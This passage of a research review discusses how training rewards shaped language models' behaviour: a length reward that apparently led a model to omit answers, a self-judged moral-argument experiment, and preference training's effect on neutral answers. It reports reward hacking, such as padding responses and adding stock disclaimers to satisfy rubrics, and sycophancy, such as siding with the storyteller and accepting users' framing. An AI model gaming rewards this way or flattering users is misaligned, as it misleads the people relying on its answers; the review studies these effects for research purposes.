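The answer line even raises the reward very slightly, because its two words count toward length. The original model averaged 108 words, and the length reward reached its cap at about 308, so one standard deviation was about 67 words. Two extra words are worth about 0.01 points.

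### The 256-token limit

The proof's assumption fails if the model runs out of tokens, as it probably did here. Sahoo and Shenk limited responses to 256 tokens in both training and testing, but the reward continued to rise with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit in 256 tokens. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half, and reached 256 at the end. Since the instructions put the answer last, many responses may have hit the limit before the answer line.

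Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this explanation from a learned preference against committing. Testing the trained model again with a higher limit, such as 1,000 tokens, would distinguish the two. The model might answer most questions if the old limit had cut off its answers, but it would still leave them out if it had learned not to commit. Sahoo and Shenk leave this test to future work. A quicker check would be to see how often the responses that ended before the limit included an answer.

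The sizes of the rewards make the cutoff explanation plausible. Stopping 20 words early to leave room for an answer would lower the reward by about 0.09 points, whereas replacing the answer line with two other words would usually gain nothing. The reward therefore favored writing up to the limit but gave almost no direct incentive to avoid a verdict. It also gave no incentive to keep the answer line, so the model could also have lost the habit of writing it.

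Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a reward for correctness. Any amount would make a long response with a correct answer score higher than the same response without one, but it would take more than about 2 points to make a bare correct answer competitive. They also suggest penalizing a missing answer by at least 0.5 points, asking for the answer first, and capping the length reward so that it stops growing before a response reaches the limit.

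### A reward for good moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) studied whether training a model to argue better would also make it judge better. They used Google's Gemma 4 4B model and moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*.

A larger Gemma model extracted 185 possible dilemmas and expressed the two conflicting duties in each as logical statements. A logic solver then checked whether a person could fulfill either duty but not both. For example, a man who can feed a starving child only by stealing bread can't both feed the child and obey the law. The researchers asked the model to argue each of the 156 dilemmas that passed under five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics.

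The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and then acted as its own judge, comparing all 28 possible pairs in both orders. The judging instructions listed 15 qualities, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument rebuts likely objections. If the winner changed when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie. The researchers estimated each argument's strength s from the results, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties:

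P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + ν e^s(B))

The number ν is greater than 1, and a larger ν means more ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong arguments would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. An argument's reward was its strength, minus a small penalty if it was longer than the group's average. Training made an argument more likely if its reward was above the average of the other seven.

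The judge's preferences were fairly close to people's. Before training, it compared 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and crowdworkers had rated. It made no consistent choice in about a third of the pairs. In the rest, it chose the higher-rated argument 78.5% of the time.

On its second pass through the dilemmas, the model used "must" and "should" more often than on its first, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. The judge's scores were more strongly associated with "must" and "should" than with any other feature. The model also used "can", "may" and "might" more often, so a simple count of hedge words might have shown more hedging even though the model was becoming more decisive.

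### More decisive, but no better at judging

The researchers tested the model on three existing benchmarks. In MoralChoice, the model chooses between two actions, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. ELEPHANT has 1,391 posts from people asking for advice about everyday conflicts. In MORABLES, the model chooses the right moral for a fable from five options. The last column below shows results for the original model with four selected examples in its prompt and no extra training.

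| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of options (ambiguous MoralChoice cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Recognized ambiguity (MoralChoice) | 16.0% | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Gave indirect advice (ELEPHANT) | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Accepted the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Sided with whoever told the story (ELEPHANT) | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
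| Chose the correct moral (MORABLES) | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

After training, the model changed its verdict less than half as often and gave indirect advice much less often. It also recognized ambiguity slightly more often, so it hadn't become more consistent by ignoring moral conflict.

The model's judgment did not improve on the other measures. It more often accepted the user's framing, meaning that it answered without questioning an assumption in the request. For example, if someone asks how to make a sister apologize, the model might suggest tactics without asking whether she did anything wrong. It also continued to side with the storyteller in over 40% of conflicts, even when the benchmark retold the same conflict from the other person's point of view.

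The figures for indirect advice and framing depend heavily on the judge. The table gives the model's own grades, but the researchers also had the larger Gemma model grade the same replies. By Gemma's grades, 11.2% of replies gave indirect advice before training and 0.6% after, while 54.3% accepted the user's framing before and 58.6% after. For each measure, both judges' grades moved in the same direction, but they differed so much on framing that those percentages mean little.

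The drop of 3.1 points on MORABLES is small but probably not due to chance in the choice of fables, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points. However, choosing a fable's moral is a fairly narrow test of moral judgment because it also depends on reading comprehension. When training also adjusted the model's hidden reasoning, the model was about as consistent but lost only about 1 point, so some of the 3.1-point loss may come from the training method rather than from decisiveness. The researchers ran each version of the experiment only once.

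De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach them in the easiest way, by accepting the premises in the prompt, but they didn't test this directly. The results with four examples partly support it, because the model became very direct and accepted far more of the users' framing. But it also sided with the storyteller much less often, so directness doesn't always come with more agreement.

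### What each reward encouraged

The comparison between the two experiments is only suggestive because they used different models and tasks. In the legal experiment, the reward did not depend on the answer and encouraged text that left no room for it. The moral experiment used a prompt for "a clear, principled, and justified recommendation", and the judge was told to consider whether each argument helped to resolve the issue. The judge's overall choices had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with its choices on the group of qualities that included helpfulness in resolving the issue.

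The moral model may therefore have become decisive because the instructions favored decisive answers. The experiment did not include a version with instructions to give a balanced answer, which would have shown how much the instructions affected the result.

Neither reward depended on whether the conclusion was right. The legal model would have scored higher on the benchmark if it had answered more often, but before training only 56% of the answers it gave were correct. The moral model became more decisive but chose the correct moral slightly less often. Improving judgment as well as decisiveness requires a reward that tests whether the verdict is correct, which is possible for legal questions with known answers but not for most disputed moral questions.

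Written scoring criteria can also reward caveats. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical criterion that requires an answer to recommend consulting a healthcare provider. A model can satisfy it by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer, even when the user doesn't need one.

The survey also summarizes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a model met 27.6% of the criteria for including particular content before training and 42.5% after. A judge using the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without them preferred the original on 78.4%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this can happen even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, because the criteria may leave out qualities such as precision and conciseness. The figures cover many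 kinds of content, so they don't show how much of the change came from disclaimers.

### Neutral answers before and after preference training

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a chatbot against a learned reward model and measured its hedging on moral questions before and after. Leng and colleagues found that RLHF tends to make models overconfident on factual questions.

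The closest experiment on moral and political questions is in *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025). They first trained several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models to imitate example conversations, then trained them on preference data using three methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a separate reward model, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its variant SimPO do not.

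At many points during training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. The table shows how the average probability of a neutral answer changed, in percentage points, when the researchers used UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset.

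| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although drops of 18 or 24 points seem fairly large. They suggest that preference training had little effect because the chosen and rejected answers in the data usually took similar stances.

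The first stage of training could have a much larger effect. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model, raised it by only 1 point. A chatbot could therefore get its neutrality from the conversations it imitates, before any reward model scores its answers.

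These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary preference training always pushes chatbots toward balance, but the "neutral" category includes refusals as well as balanced answers. The researchers checked 500 neutral conversations from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced. If the later training mainly removed refusals, the share of balanced answers could have stayed the same or risen.

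Bhatia and colleagues also created pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and trained one version of the WildChat model to prefer support and another to prefer opposition. With DPO, the probability of a neutral answer about abortion fell by about 85 points in both versions, while with PPO it changed by no more than 1 point. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a lighter penalty did allow larger changes. But the DPO runs also used a learning rate 20 times higher, so the choice of method may not explain the whole difference.

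All 11 topics divide people, so the experiment can't show what happens to verdicts on settled questions. Researchers could repeat the PPO runs with cases such as the locked fire exits, and separately count direct verdicts, tentative verdicts, both-sides answers and refusals before and after training.
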